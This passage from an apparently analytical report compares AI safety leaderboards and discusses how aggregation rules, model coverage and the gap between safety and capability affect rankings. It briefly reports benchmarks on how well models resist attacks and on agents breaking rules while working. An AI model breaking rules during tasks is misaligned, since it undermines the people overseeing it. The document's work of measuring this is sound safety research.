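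Grok's position changes most, from last in the first two columns to among the leaders in the third. Aggregation probably doesn't explain the change. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks in every field, and Grok 4.5 in none, so no reweighting of the fields could put Grok ahead of them. A newer version may have improved, or Grok may be better at honest work for ordinary users than at resisting attackers. The ODCV-Bench results slightly favour improvement, because that benchmark also tests whether agents break rules while working, and Grok 4.20 came last of 12. However, its scenarios were artificial, while Arena's sessions came from real users. Testing Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 on both kinds of task would show which explanation is right.

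Arena's lists can also differ because they measure different things, even when they draw on the same kind of data, real users' agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are both among the leaders on alignment, and Arena's summary names Sol first. But Opus scored higher on performance in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, at +20.35% to Sol's +13.72%. The most capable agent may therefore not be the most honest one.

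The rankings also cover different models, and they can disagree only about the models they share. Arena's agent safety ranking includes no closed models, and FAR.AI's leaderboard includes no open-weight ones. Comparing the safety of the two groups requires a ranking that covers both, such as the index from Artificial Analysis, but even there the two groups are tested under different conditions.

### Data for a full re-aggregation

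No study appears to have recalculated any of these six rankings in full under several aggregation rules. The checks above cover only a few models or a few signals, so they can't show how many models would change position in a full ranking.

The best data for a full test come from HELM Safety. Stanford AIMS has released verdicts for 81 models on 400 HarmBench prompts, 450 XSTest prompts and 100 SimpleSafetyTests prompts about severe harms. Every model was tested on every prompt, for a total of 76,950 verdicts.

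Within a single test, a pass rate and a Rasch model would rank the models in the same order, because every model has a verdict on every prompt. A Rasch fit to the HarmBench verdicts would need a prior, since one of the 81 models received the same verdict on every prompt. The choice of rule matters more for combining the three tests. A researcher could compare the rankings produced by the mean, the mean win rate, each model's worst test score and a range of weights on refusals, then resample the prompts to see which changes in order are larger than chance would produce. Since each model has only one verdict per prompt, the data can't show how the order would change over repeated attempts.

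Petrova and Burden have also published a leaderboard and dataset for their 24 models and 904 scenarios. Readers could use them to rank the models with equal weight on each of the six categories, or by each model's worst category.

Outsiders mostly have only totals for the 2026 rankings. Gray Swan lets anyone reuse the data behind its charts, which is enough to try different ways of combining hazards. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but it could release verdicts under coded item numbers. Arena has published its leaderboard history and the software it uses to rank models from votes. It has also promised recalculated scores for the redefined signals, which would show how far each model moved. The most useful release for the agent safety ranking would be the 55,125 individual verdicts, labelled by model, request and run. Anyone could then calculate the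 failure rate for any number of attempts up to five and check whether Inkling 2 Small still comes first.
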